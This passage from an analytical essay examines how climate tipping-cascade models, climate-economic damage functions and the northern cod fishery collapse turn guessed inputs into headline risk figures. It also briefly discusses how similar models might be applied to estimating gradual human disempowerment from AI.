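| AMOC to West Antarctica | +1.5 | Heat builds up in the Southern Ocean |
| West Antarctica to AMOC | ±3 | Meltwater has opposing effects |
| AMOC to Amazon | ±2 to ±4 | Rainfall shifts, in an unclear direction |

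Suppose the AMOC would tip at 4 °C by itself, Greenland has already tipped, the link between them has a moderate strength of 5, and d is 0.2. Greenland then contributes 0.2 × 5/10 × 2 = 0.2 of the 0.385 required to tip the AMOC. Warming has to contribute only the remaining 0.185, which it does at 4 × 0.185/0.385, or about 1.9 °C, roughly half the original threshold.

The maximum values of s are the experts' multipliers. Where an expert had said that Greenland's melting could make an AMOC collapse up to ten times as likely, Wunderling and colleagues drew a strength at random between 1 and 10. But a multiplier acts on a probability, while s acts on the state of an ocean current, and no rule converts one into the other. The mismatch is clearest at a multiplier of 1, which means that one change has no effect on another. In the equation, with d at 1, a link of strength 1 contributes 0.2 and cuts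 the threshold by about half.

There are almost no data on the remaining parameter, d, so Wunderling and colleagues tried 51 values from 0 to 1. They ran the model for every combination of these values with 81 temperatures from 0 to 8 °C, 100 random draws of the thresholds and link strengths, and nine versions of the network, about 3.7 million runs in total. There were nine versions because each of the two unclear links could be positive, negative or absent.

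### Where the 61% comes from

The table shows what happened in the runs by 2 °C of warming. Each row includes all values of d from zero up to the cap, and the figures are rounded.

| Cap on d | Any element tips | Exactly one tips | Cascade of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 61% | 56% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 42% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 31% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 61% | 26% | 34% |
| 1.00 | 61% | 22% | 39% |

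The interactions are the reason for building the model, yet they make no difference to the 61%. The thresholds account for it. In each run the computer picks Greenland's threshold evenly from 0.8 to 3.2 °C. Half of that range lies above 2 °C, so Greenland's threshold is above 2 °C in half of the runs. West Antarctica's range is 0.8 to 5.5 °C, and 3.5/4.7, or 74.5%, of it lies above 2 °C. The other two elements cannot tip by themselves below 3.5 °C. The share of runs in which at least one threshold has been passed is therefore

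1 − 0.5 × 0.745 = 63%.

This calculation ignores the links, the random sampling and the 0.1 °C temperature steps, and these omissions could easily account for the remaining two points. The coupling mostly determines what happens after the first element tips. It has little influence on whether anything tips at all, because the other elements are still near −1 when the first one tips.

The 63% also depends on the assumption that every temperature within a range is equally likely to be the threshold. Earlier research supplied the ends of the ranges but gave no reason to assume this. If the probability instead peaked near 1.5 °C for both ice sheets and fell in a straight line to zero at each end of the range, the result would be 77%. With peaks at 2.5 °C for Greenland and 4 °C for West Antarctica, it would be 41%. In *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management*,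 the estimated probabilities of passing the thresholds for Greenland and Arctic sea ice also changed with the assumed curve.

Wunderling and colleagues also assumed independence, drawing every threshold and link strength separately, although they acknowledge that some of the links are probably related. The thresholds could be related too, for instance if scientists have misjudged how all ice sheets respond to heat. The share would fall from 63% to 50% if a low threshold for Greenland always came with a low one for West Antarctica, and rise to about 75% if a low threshold for one always came with a high one for the other.

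Wunderling and colleagues call their model a "hypotheses generator" for more detailed models to examine, and do not present the 61% as a forecast. The Potsdam Institute's press release for the study, *Tipping elements can destabilize each other, leading to climate domino effects* (2021), quotes one of them calling it "a risk analysis, not a prediction". But the release also gives the headline result that a third of simulations show domino effects by 2 °C, which readers could easily take for a one-in-three chance. If d had been capped at 0.10, that share would have been one in twenty.

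Later work has made this reading more likely. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* defines tipping risk as the probability that at least one of the same four elements has tipped, then calculates it as the percentage of model runs in which at least one has. That percentage equals the probability only if the random draws reflect how likely each value of the thresholds and link strengths really is.

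"By 2 °C" refers to a level of warming, not a date. Each run holds the temperature constant for at least 98,000 years, twenty times Greenland's 4,900 years, until nothing changes any more. A cascade that appears in such a run might not begin for many centuries, and timing can affect whether it happens at all. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) discusses a simple model of Greenland and the AMOC in which whether the current tips depends on how the ice sheet's collapse unfolds over time, as well as on how much ice is finally lost.

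### Which unknowns matter

The model is more useful for comparing the unknowns. If glaciologists learned that Greenland's threshold was above 2 °C, the hand-calculated 63% chance that something tips by 2 °C would fall to about 26%. The same discovery about West Antarctica would lower it only to 50%. Researchers who want to refine this estimate should therefore study Greenland first, and could leave the interactions for later.

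The risk of a cascade depends much more on whether the real links between tipping elements are negligible or modest than on whether they are strong or very strong. Raising the cap on d from 0.10 to 0.25 nearly quadruples the share of runs with a cascade, from 5% to 19%, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds only five percentage points. Similarly, the temperatures at which the AMOC and West Antarctica tip fall steeply until d reaches about 0.2 and then level off. At full interaction strength, the average threshold is about 2.75 °C lower for the AMOC and 1.2 °C lower for West Antarctica.

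The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes the cumulative risk from interacting tipping elements as substantially greater than studying each element separately would suggest. In the model of Wunderling and colleagues, interactions substantially increase the number of elements that tip by 2 °C, but not the probability that at least one tips.

Some of the other findings follow from the model's inputs. Greenland starts up to 65% of the cascades, probably because its threshold range is the lowest, as Wunderling and colleagues point out. The Amazon starts none because it has no outgoing links in the model. The AMOC is the main connector because it is linked to every other element. The effect of the strong negative link from the AMOC back to Greenland would have been hard to guess. It protects Greenland, raising its average threshold, but doesn't protect the network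 as a whole. An earlier study with a simpler model had suggested that this feedback might stabilise the whole system.

### A newer model with a thermostat

The 2021 model includes the effect of temperature on the tipping elements but leaves out their effect on temperature. Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk (2025), in *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model*, added that feedback. In their model, Amazon dieback warms the world by another 0.2 °C, and AMOC collapse cools the world by 0.5 °C. They also updated the threshold ranges and added two elements: low-lying basins of the East Antarctic ice sheet, and the sinking of cold water in the Labrador and Irminger seas near Greenland.

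Now 95% of runs contain a tipping event by 2 °C, up from 61%. The share is 95% with or without the feedback. An element has to tip before it can change the temperature, so the feedback cannot affect the first event.

Most of the increase again follows from the ranges, which are now 0.8–3.0 °C for Greenland, 1.0–3.0 °C for West Antarctica and 1.4–8.0 °C for the AMOC. The hand calculation for these three gives 1 − 0.455 × 0.5 × 0.909, or 79%. Including the Labrador and Irminger seas, at 1.1–3.8 °C, raises it to 86%. The ranges for the Amazon and the East Antarctic basins start at 2 °C, so they add nothing. With d capped at 0.10, the model itself gives 85%.

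The other ten points come from the interactions, which do affect the first event here. The new network has eleven links that make tipping more likely, compared with four in the old one, and elements that have begun to shift but not yet tipped can probably cause one another to tip. The strengths of the new links have less support than those of the old ones, because nobody has asked a panel of experts about them. Bdolach and colleagues describe one value as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen".

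The feedback does affect the size of cascades. With the cap at 1, cascades of five or six elements occur in 7% of runs with the feedback and 10% without it, because a collapsing ocean current cools the planet and keeps some of the remaining elements from tipping. With the cap at 0.10, the effect reverses. The ice sheets tend to tip first, and the slight warming they cause raises the share of runs with cascades of two or more elements from 10% to 13%. The feedback also lets the Amazon start cascades, although it has no outgoing links, because its dieback warms the rest of the world.

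### The dispute over thresholds and dates

All these models assume that each element has a threshold, even if nobody knows where it is. Kopp and his co-authors doubt this for the AMOC. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025), they point out that in at least some global climate models the current collapses in one run and persists in another, although greenhouse gases follow the same path. More research can narrow down a threshold that exists, but it can't find a single critical temperature if the outcome depends partly on chance.

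This objection barely affects the 61%, which comes from the ice sheets. It is more serious for the cascades, because many of them pass through the AMOC. Each run of the network models gives the AMOC one fixed threshold, so the random draws represent uncertainty about the threshold but leave out chance variation in the ocean.

Kopp and colleagues also object to the term "tipping point", because people now use it for changes with little in common. Ice-sheet loss is irreversible but slow on a human timescale, and Arctic summer sea ice, an early example, seems to shrink in proportion to the warming. They object more strongly to applying the term to societies, where it can make a change look inevitable while people are still contesting it. Even the original case, a threshold beyond which white residents left American neighbourhoods, fits the data poorly.

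Kopp and colleagues would rather describe many of these dangers as "unknown-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes. Planners would write a detailed account of how such an outcome might unfold and prepare for it, without implying a probability. Kopp and colleagues want separate labels for outcomes that scientists consider improbable and outcomes whose probability they don't know, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, has applied "low-likelihood" to both.

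Tim Lenton, who helped bring the idea of tipping points into climate science, rejected the criticism. In Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*, he says that the critics misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to define the term, and that "tipping points are real and are well established in both climate and social systems". He has a good case for ice sheets, since both models and past climates point to self-sustaining losses. But even if the AMOC has a real threshold, estimates of it range from 1.4 to 8.0 °C, which makes it of little use for setting a limit on warming.

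In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen predicted that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century. They fitted an equation with a tipping point to about 150 years of North Atlantic sea-surface temperatures, which they used as a proxy for the current, and extended the trend until the equation reached the tipping point.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on artificial data from a system that cannot tip. The method produced a collapse date every time, because it assumes that a collapse is coming. They then applied it to the real AMOC with other temperature records and other proxies. The predicted dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700, and in some cases the method predicted no collapse. One problem is that few ships measured the ocean in the nineteenth century.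 Researchers have filled the gaps with smooth estimates, so the sea appears to fluctuate more in later decades, which the method can register as a loss of stability. The method also assumes that the pressure on the current keeps growing at a constant rate, which for carbon dioxide would require fast-growing fossil fuel use.

Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer in Potsdam, had partly defended the prediction. He agreed that one study is limited evidence, but argued that several approaches with similar conclusions "must be taken very seriously", especially for a risk that people want to rule out almost completely. His argument is a good reason to worry about the AMOC, but it does not make the predicted date reliable. Two older ways of extrapolating the trend also tend to give dates that are too early, even in simulations that meet all their assumptions, so agreement between methods may partly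 reflect shared errors.

Ben-Yami and colleagues do not dismiss the danger either. They accept that statistical warning signs can show that the AMOC has become less stable, and object only to using those signs to predict when it will collapse. Once they allow for uncertainty in the data, the predicted dates range from 2050 to infinity. Several of them repeated the objection two years later in Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*.

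### What an AI model would inherit

Researchers have used the same cubic equation in economics and political science, so it would be easy to build a version for gradual disempowerment. Suppose someone believes that the economy will stop serving people once AI does between 30% and 90% of all work, and that the state will stop serving them at between 40% and 100%. If AI does 60% of the work and every threshold in each range is equally likely, the economy tips in half of the simulations and the state in a third. At least one tips in 1 − 1/2 × 2/3, or two-thirds, of them. Someone could run a million simulations and report that 67% end in disempowerment, but that figure would be determined by the two guessed ranges.

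Such a model could still show which guess matters most. If losing either system counts as disempowerment, the thresholds will largely determine the result, as they did for the 61%. If only losing both counts, the coupling between the systems matters much more, and it would be worth finding out whether it is negligible or modest before debating how strong it could become.

The method of Kriegler and colleagues may transfer to AI better than the simulations do. An unsure AI researcher could give a range of 10% to 90% instead of a single figure, or decline to answer. A panel might then agree on a lower bound high enough to justify precautions, even if its upper bound was uninformative. The bets used to elicit these ranges would have to be hypothetical, since nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, but a bet on whether Greenland's ice sheet will melt over several thousand years is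 no easier to settle.

The climate panel also had advantages that an AI panel would lack. Its members could draw on ice cores, ocean measurements and known physical mechanisms, and they judged end states that anyone could recognise, such as an ice-free Greenland. Someone would have to define equivalent end states for disempowerment before an AI panel could judge them.

A panel on AI should also ask about links that slow a cascade. Kulveit and his co-authors describe mostly reinforcing links. But people who lose their jobs to AI may vote for limits on automation while their votes still count, much as a weakening AMOC would cool Greenland. In the climate models, the effect of such a link depends on its strength and on what else it influences. Cooling from a weaker AMOC protects Greenland, but the AMOC's collapse makes West Antarctica more likely to tip.

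## Damage functions in climate economics

Models of tipping cascades describe physical changes, such as melted ice and altered currents. To estimate what warming would cost, economists use a damage function, an equation that converts degrees of warming into lost economic output. Governments have relied on the results to decide how much it is worth paying to avoid a ton of carbon dioxide. But nobody has observed a modern economy at 3 °C of warming, let alone 6 °C, so estimates at those temperatures depend on the equation rather than on data.

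### From emissions to lost output

An integrated assessment model joins a model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. The most widely used is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first built around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the current version, DICE-2023. It moves forward in five-year steps:

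1. Capital, labour and technology produce the world's output.
2. Production causes emissions, minus whatever share climate policy prevents.
3. Greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere and raise the temperature.
4. The damage function converts the temperature into a share of output lost.
5. People consume or invest what is left, and the investment becomes capital for the next step.

The output that remains is

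Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y.

Y is what the economy would otherwise produce, Λ is the share it spends on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share it loses to climate damage. If Λ is 1% and Ω is 3%, about 96% of output is left. In this model the climate affects people only through Ω, so floods, crop failures and deaths from heat count only to the extent that modellers have included them in Ω.

The model then calculates the path of emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare, counting later generations somewhat less than earlier ones. Under the policies of 2023, warming reaches 3.6 °C in 2100 and the loss is 4.4% of output, compared with 2.6 °C and 2.3% on the best path. The model also gives the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. For 2020, this is $66 under existing policies and $50 on the best path.

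The shape of the damage function helps to explain why warming exceeds 2 °C on the best path. In DICE, damage grows smoothly with temperature, so there is no threshold at 2 °C that would justify stopping there. When Barrage and Nordhaus tripled the damage function, the 2 °C target passed the cost–benefit test.

### Two curves that agree up to 3 °C

In the 2016 version of DICE, the share of output lost is

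Ω = 0.00236 × T²,

where T is the warming since pre-industrial times. At 3 °C the loss is 9 × 0.236%, or 2.1%, and at 6 °C it is 36 × 0.236%, or 8.5%. Economic growth makes such a loss look small. If incomes grow by 2% a year for 150 years, they rise about 19-fold, and after an 8.5% loss people are still about 18 times as rich as today.

In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found it hard to believe that 12 °C of warming would cause a loss of only 26%, as implied by a 2008 DICE curve nearly identical to the 2016 one. Limits on how much heat the human body can shed suggest that, at about that level of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where the weather could kill a person within six hours at least once a year.

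Weitzman proposed a different formula for the share of consumption that remains:

C = 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754].

The term with 20.46 reproduces the old DICE curve. The last term is very small at low temperatures, at 0.008 for 3 °C, but it reaches 0.91 at 6 °C and dominates at higher temperatures. Weitzman obtained the two numbers in that term by assuming that the world would lose half its consumption at 6 °C and 99% at 12 °C, then fitting the curve to both points. He acknowledged that the two losses were his own judgement, writing, "All damage functions are made up—especially for extreme situations."

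| Warming | Loss in DICE-2016 | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss in Weitzman's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 4 °C | 3.8% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 6 °C | 8.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 34% | 50% | 99% |

Up to 3 °C of warming, the damage curves differ by no more than about one percentage point. The studies behind them disagree by more than that, so the evidence cannot show which curve is right. At 6 °C, the loss on Weitzman's curve is six times the loss in DICE-2016. Nordhaus chose a quadratic curve in 1992 and has used it almost ever since, according to *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026).

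The shape of the damage function matters even if the world never reaches 6 °C, because nobody knows how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. Suppose warming is equally likely to be 1.5 °C or 4.5 °C. The average warming is 3 °C, but the expected loss is larger than the loss at 3 °C because damage rises faster than temperature. The expected loss is 3.9% with DICE-2023, compared with 3.1% at 3 °C, and nearly 8% with Weitzman's curve, compared with 3%. The standard run of DICE-2023 leaves out this difference because it assumes a single, mid-range climate response.

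In the working-paper version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) attach a "warning label" to their damage function when it is applied to large temperature increases, because they fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4 °C of warming.

### Where the numbers came from

Many older estimates added up the losses in sectors such as farming, coastal property and health, then subtracted the benefits. This method tends to leave out anything without a price. Barrage and Nordhaus note that the studies they used generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) explains that researchers have to compare the economy with a hypothetical one without climate change, including the effects on prices, trade and supply chains, rather than just add up the costs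 of individual disasters.

Other economists estimated the effects of warming by comparing incomes in warm and cold places today. This assumes that a place that warms will come to resemble one that has always been warm. Weitzman accepted the method only for small temperature changes. He observed that people live very well in places 12 °C warmer than Yakutsk, in Siberia, but this is little evidence of what would happen if the planet's average temperature rose by 12 °C.

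A few more damage estimates came from expert surveys. In a survey of 19 experts that Nordhaus published in 1994, natural scientists expected losses 20 to 30 times as large as mainstream economists did. The average of such answers depends mostly on how many experts from each profession the survey includes.

For DICE-2016, Nordhaus fitted a quadratic curve to 26 published estimates. *The mortality cost of carbon* reports that he gave most of them very little weight, because later work had replaced them or their methods were poor. Some of the most heavily weighted estimates included deaths caused by climate change and others did not, so the 2.1% figure combines estimates of different quantities.

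The DICE-2023 damage estimate of 3.1% at 3 °C combines 1.6 percentage points from an updated literature review, 1 point from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 points that Barrage and Nordhaus added as their own allowance for everything missing. Other reviews give much higher totals. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner's 2017 meta-analysis offered several estimates, from which *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* took a loss of 6.7% at 3 °C and Barrage and Nordhaus took 9%. Using the 9% in DICE-2023 raises the social cost of carbon on the optimal path from $50 to $124.

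### False precision and fat tails

In 2013 the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued that climate-economic models were close to useless for policy. He said that their damage functions had no basis in theory or data, that arbitrary inputs such as the discount rate drove their results, and that they gave no information about a catastrophe, which was the main reason to worry. A social cost of carbon stated to the dollar, in his view, gave a false impression of knowledge. He suggested starting instead from plausible catastrophic outcomes and assigning them rough probabilities. This makes the assumptions clearer, but the probabilities are just as hard to check. The same problem applies to AI, where Critch and Duvenaud have taken roughly this approach.

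Weitzman made the more specific criticism that the expected loss may depend mostly on very unlikely temperatures, about which the data provide almost no information. To show this, he used three probability curves for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. All three gave a 50% chance of at least 3 °C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5 °C, in line with the science of the time.

| Eventual warming from doubled CO₂ | Fat tail | Intermediate tail | Thin tail |
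|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| At least 6 °C | 6.4% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| At least 10 °C | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.00007% |

Some economic models treated greenhouse gas concentrations equivalent to 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide as acceptable, compared with a pre-industrial level of 280. At 750, there is about a 19% chance of eventual warming of at least 6 °C and about a 1% chance of at least 12 °C. Under Weitzman's damage function, 6 °C of warming would eliminate half of all consumption, and 12 °C would eliminate 99%.

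Weitzman used a welfare function in which each further loss of consumption does more harm the poorer people are. If consumption is C, with 1 as the normal level, welfare is −1/(2C²). Losing half of consumption then lowers welfare by 1.5 units, and losing 99% lowers it by about 5,000. A 19% chance of losing half adds about 0.3 units to the expected loss, while a 1% chance of losing 99% adds 50, so the less likely outcome accounts for nearly all of the expected loss.

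Weitzman simply assumed that warming could not exceed 18 °C. Without a limit, his fat-tailed curve and damage function together give an infinite expected loss, so the result depends on where the limit is set. Weitzman showed that the tail can dominate the calculation, but his method can't determine how large the expected loss is.

Nordhaus replied that tails dominate only under special assumptions, and that a catastrophe would also require governments to do nothing as the danger became clear. Weitzman doubted that waiting would be safe, citing calculations in which about 70% of the extra carbon dioxide remains in the air a century after all emissions stop, and about 40% after a thousand years.

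Barrage and Nordhaus defend simple models by arguing that a model need not copy the world to clarify a trade-off, such as the one between consumption now and later. They also point out that different models give similar values for the social cost of carbon once they use the same discount rate. But this dependence on the discount rate supports part of Pindyck's case. In DICE-2023, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $32 at a 5% discount rate and $485 at 1%, and economists have argued for decades about which rate is right.

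There is also evidence that the high end of the damage curve matters less than Weitzman thought, at least for some questions. *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* tested damage functions in which half of output is lost at 6 °C of warming, or even at 4 °C. In most settings, this changed the optimal carbon price less than assumptions about how the damage is distributed between rich and poor. The likely reason is that the optimal policy keeps the world from getting that hot. The result is therefore less reassuring for a forecaster who expects governments to choose badly.

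### Adding tipping points

A quadratic curve has no thresholds, and most economists had ignored tipping points or treated them very crudely. Dietz, Rising and colleagues tried to correct this in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021). They found 52 papers that modelled the economic effects of at least one tipping point, only 21 of which had a basis in geophysics. From these they built a single model with eight tipping points and separate damages for 180 countries.

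Together, the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with a one-in-ten chance of more than doubling it. Methane from the seabed and thawing permafrost had the largest effects. The tipping points cut world consumption by about 1% at 3 °C and about 1.4% at 6 °C. Dietz and colleagues described most of their numbers as "probable underestimates", because the literature had not yet covered some tipping points and kinds of damage, or many of the interactions.

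The economist Steve Keen and several natural scientists, including Tim Lenton, argued in a letter to the journal that losses this small could not be reconciled with what scientists expect of a world in which these parts of the climate have tipped. In the title of their reply, Dietz and colleagues called the modelling "informative even if estimates are a probable lower bound".

Barrage and Nordhaus added the 1% lower bound to their central estimate for DICE-2023, where it no longer looks like a minimum. They also assumed that this correction for missing thresholds grows smoothly with the square of temperature, like the rest of their damage curve, which makes it 4% at 6 °C instead of 1.4%.

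### The study that central banks adopted

Newer damage functions mostly come from weather records. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published an influential one in *Nature*. They used decades of data from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how economic growth changed after unusual weather, including temperature swings, rainfall, wet days and extreme downpours as well as average temperature. Earlier studies tended to assume that a hot year either reduces output once or lowers growth for good. Kotz and his co-authors instead estimated from the data how long the effect lasted, up to ten years.

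"The economic commitment of climate change" (Kotz et al., 2024) projected that by mid-century world income would be 19% lower than without climate change, with a likely range of 11–29%, almost regardless of emissions. Newspapers reported this as $38 trillion a year. By 2100 the loss could reach 62%, about three times as much as in similar earlier studies (Retraction Watch, 2025).

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors with 147 members, publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test their resilience. Its new long-term scenarios in November 2024 used the Kotz function, and NGFS (2024) reported that projected losses had "significantly increased". According to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, projected losses for 3 °C of warming at the end of the century rose from 7–14% to around 30%.

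The high loss estimates appealed partly because of their size. *Understanding the economic losses from climate change*, a World Commerce Review article on the scenarios, explained that high estimates suited an exercise meant to test severe but plausible outcomes. That aim is sensible for a stress test, but an estimate can be high either because the danger is great or because the estimate is wrong, and choosing from the top of the range raises the chance of choosing a wrong one.

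Solomon Hsiang of Stanford and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, found an anomaly in the data behind a projection of economic losses from climate change by removing one country at a time, the Daily Herald reported. Most removals hardly changed the result. Without Uzbekistan, however, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100, according to The Daily Climate. They published the finding in August 2025 as *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*.

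In the faulty data, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by nearly 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures cited by the news agency Fergana range from a 0.2% fall to 7.7% growth over the past 40 years. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the problem to the years 1995–1999, for which the data used market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices. When the series switched to another source in 2000, the mismatch looked like a collapse. One small country could have such an effect because a standard regression minimises squared errors, so a single error of 90% counts as much as 900 errors of 3%.

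Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK, pointed out that 1,600 regions provide much less evidence than 1,600 independent cases would, because regions that share an economy tend to do well or badly together. Kotz and his co-authors had largely ignored this correlation, much as the rating agencies had underestimated how likely mortgage securities were to fail together. Schötz argued that the results were no longer statistically significant once the correlation was properly accounted for.

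Kotz and his co-authors accepted most of the criticism. They corrected the Uzbek figures, dropped growth rates that straddled two data sources, added a control for slow economic trends, and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 km of each other. The mid-century estimate fell from 19% to 17%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Schötz was not satisfied, because regions more than 500 km apart can also belong to the same economic zone.

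The journal decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the three scientists retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility and said they would submit a new version for review. On the same day, NGFS (2025) told users to bear the retraction in mind, promised a new method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and announced an independent scientific committee. In late October 2026, the NGFS's list of recent publications did not yet include the new scenarios.

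The revised 17% depends on extra controls as well as the repaired data, so its closeness to the original 19% is less reassuring than it looks. Hsiang's team got 6% by dropping one country and using the same method. The 17% and 6% figures come from almost the same records, so much of the gap between them reflects choices about the equation. The error came to light within about sixteen months because Kotz and his co-authors had published their data and others could rerun the analysis.

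### Much larger estimates, and the work of 2026

Bilal and Känzig (2024) argue in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* that studies of local weather miss part of the harm from global warming. Such studies compare regions that had a hot year with regions that did not, which removes any effect shared by all of them. Global warming affects every region at once, and when the whole planet is unusually warm, storms, droughts and other extremes become more common in many places. Bilal and Känzig therefore studied how the world economy responds to natural swings in global temperature.

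Bilal and Känzig estimate much larger losses from warming than earlier studies, which they said in a presentation implied losses of 1–3% of output per degree. In the November 2024 version of their paper, they estimated a loss of 12% per degree and a social cost of carbon of $1,367. In the January 2026 revision, they estimated a long-run loss of more than 20% per degree and a social cost above $1,200. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2026.

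Bilal and Känzig have a good argument that local studies leave something out, but the size of the effect is less certain. There is only one global temperature per year, so they have far fewer independent observations than a study of a thousand regions. Anything else that moved the world economy in an unusually warm year could distort their result. Local studies can filter out such worldwide shocks, but doing so also filters out the effect that Bilal and Känzig want to measure.

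Other recent work has not narrowed the range. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) draws on a review of 69 estimates, and the best-fitting of seven curves gives a loss of about 2.1% at 3 °C, the same as DICE-2016. It also uses an equation in which 3 °C of warming reduces growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year. This loss accumulates. If the world would otherwise grow by 2% a year, 75 years of growth at 1.4% would leave it 36% poorer than it would have been.

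Growth equations can also err in the opposite direction, by overstating the benefits of warming. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares several damage functions, including some that act on growth, and runs them to 2300. In the coldest countries, such as Mongolia, Iceland and Finland, the projected benefits can reach thousands of times the size of the original economy, which no economist expects. They become this large because even 3% of extra growth a year, compounded for 275 years, multiplies an economy about 3,400 times.

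Most projections add the same amount of warming to every day of the year, although seasons warm at different rates. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November 2026) accounts for this and finds that it increases the damage to growth at mid-century by about 16%. This correction is useful but tiny compared with the gap between damage estimates of 2% at 3 °C and 20% for each degree.

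Other damage estimates may also contain errors. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Pielke (2026) reports major errors in two papers that link heat waves to trillions of dollars in losses, and calls for their retraction. Pielke is a long-standing critic of such research, but he built on a reanalysis in *Science Advances* and released his data and code, so others can test his claim.

### Growing richer while losing influence

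An estimate of AI disempowerment would have to extrapolate even further beyond its data. Suppose researchers found that citizens lose 1% of their influence over a government once AI does 10% of its work. A straight line through that point implies a loss of 9% when AI does 90% of the work. A quadratic curve implies 81%, and a cubic curve implies that citizens lose all their influence before AI does half the work. All three fit the evidence equally well, so the forecast depends on the choice of exponent. Better measurements at 10% would not help much, just as better estimates at 2 °C do not settle the dispute between Nordhaus and Weitzman. Evidence about how influence is lost would help more, for instance whether officials stop answering to voters gradually or all at once.

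A more serious problem is that DICE measures harm as a fall in output, whereas AI would probably raise output while people lost influence. A standard damage function would therefore count relative disempowerment as a benefit. DICE also uses average consumption per person, so it could not distinguish a world where everyone shares the gains from one where a few owners take nearly all of them.

One could put a price on lost influence and subtract it from consumption, which Barrage and Nordhaus already interpret broadly to include leisure, health and the natural environment, and possibly the welfare of other species. But in their equation damage multiplies output, so enough growth can make up for almost any loss. If AI made the world ten times richer and the loss of influence counted as a 50% loss, people would still be five times better off. Weitzman preferred to subtract climate damage from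 welfare as a separate term, which makes it much harder for wealth to compensate for a ruined climate. Whether money can make up for lost influence is a question about values, and a modeller who copied the DICE equation would be assuming that it can, whatever the data.

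## The collapse of the northern cod fishery

Economic output could keep growing while people lost influence, just as catches can stay good while the fish run out. The best-known case is northern cod, which live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland (management areas 2J, 3K and 3L). In the mid-1980s, Canadian government scientists believed the stock had grown more than fivefold in a decade. In July 1992, the government closed the fishery because so few cod were left. The scientists had relied partly on how much trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing, and trawlers could still find cod until very late.

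### Estimates and quotas in the 1980s

Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign fleets fished the area heavily, and fell to about 140,000 tonnes by 1978. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 miles from its coast and cut fishing sharply, and the stock began to recover. Baird and Bishop, in *Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO divisions 2J+3KL*, estimated that the stock of cod aged four and over grew from about 280,000 tonnes in 1976 to 1.5 million tonnes in 1986. (NAFO is the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization.) Under a rule of catching roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year, the 1988 catch would have been 293,000 tonnes, but the government set the quota at 266,000 tonnes.

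As Baird, Bishop and Murphy recount, scientists realised in autumn 1988 that they had overestimated the stock. With new data and a new method, the same rule gave a quota of only 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the government set it at 235,000. If a stock is half as large as managers believe, a quota meant to take 20% of it takes 40%. Scientists later estimated that fishing in 1989 was intense enough to remove about 43% of cod aged seven to nine in a year.

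The error took years to emerge because scientists can't complete their estimate of how many cod were born in a given year until all those fish are dead. They can then add up the catches at each age and allow for natural deaths. Before that, they need an index of abundance to estimate how many are still alive. The estimate for the current year, on which the quota depends, is therefore the least reliable. In 1986, fish born between 1980 and 1982 made up about 80% of the estimated stock, and they still had most of their lives ahead of them. Later assessments kept lowering the earlier estimates. Fisheries scientists call this a retrospective pattern.

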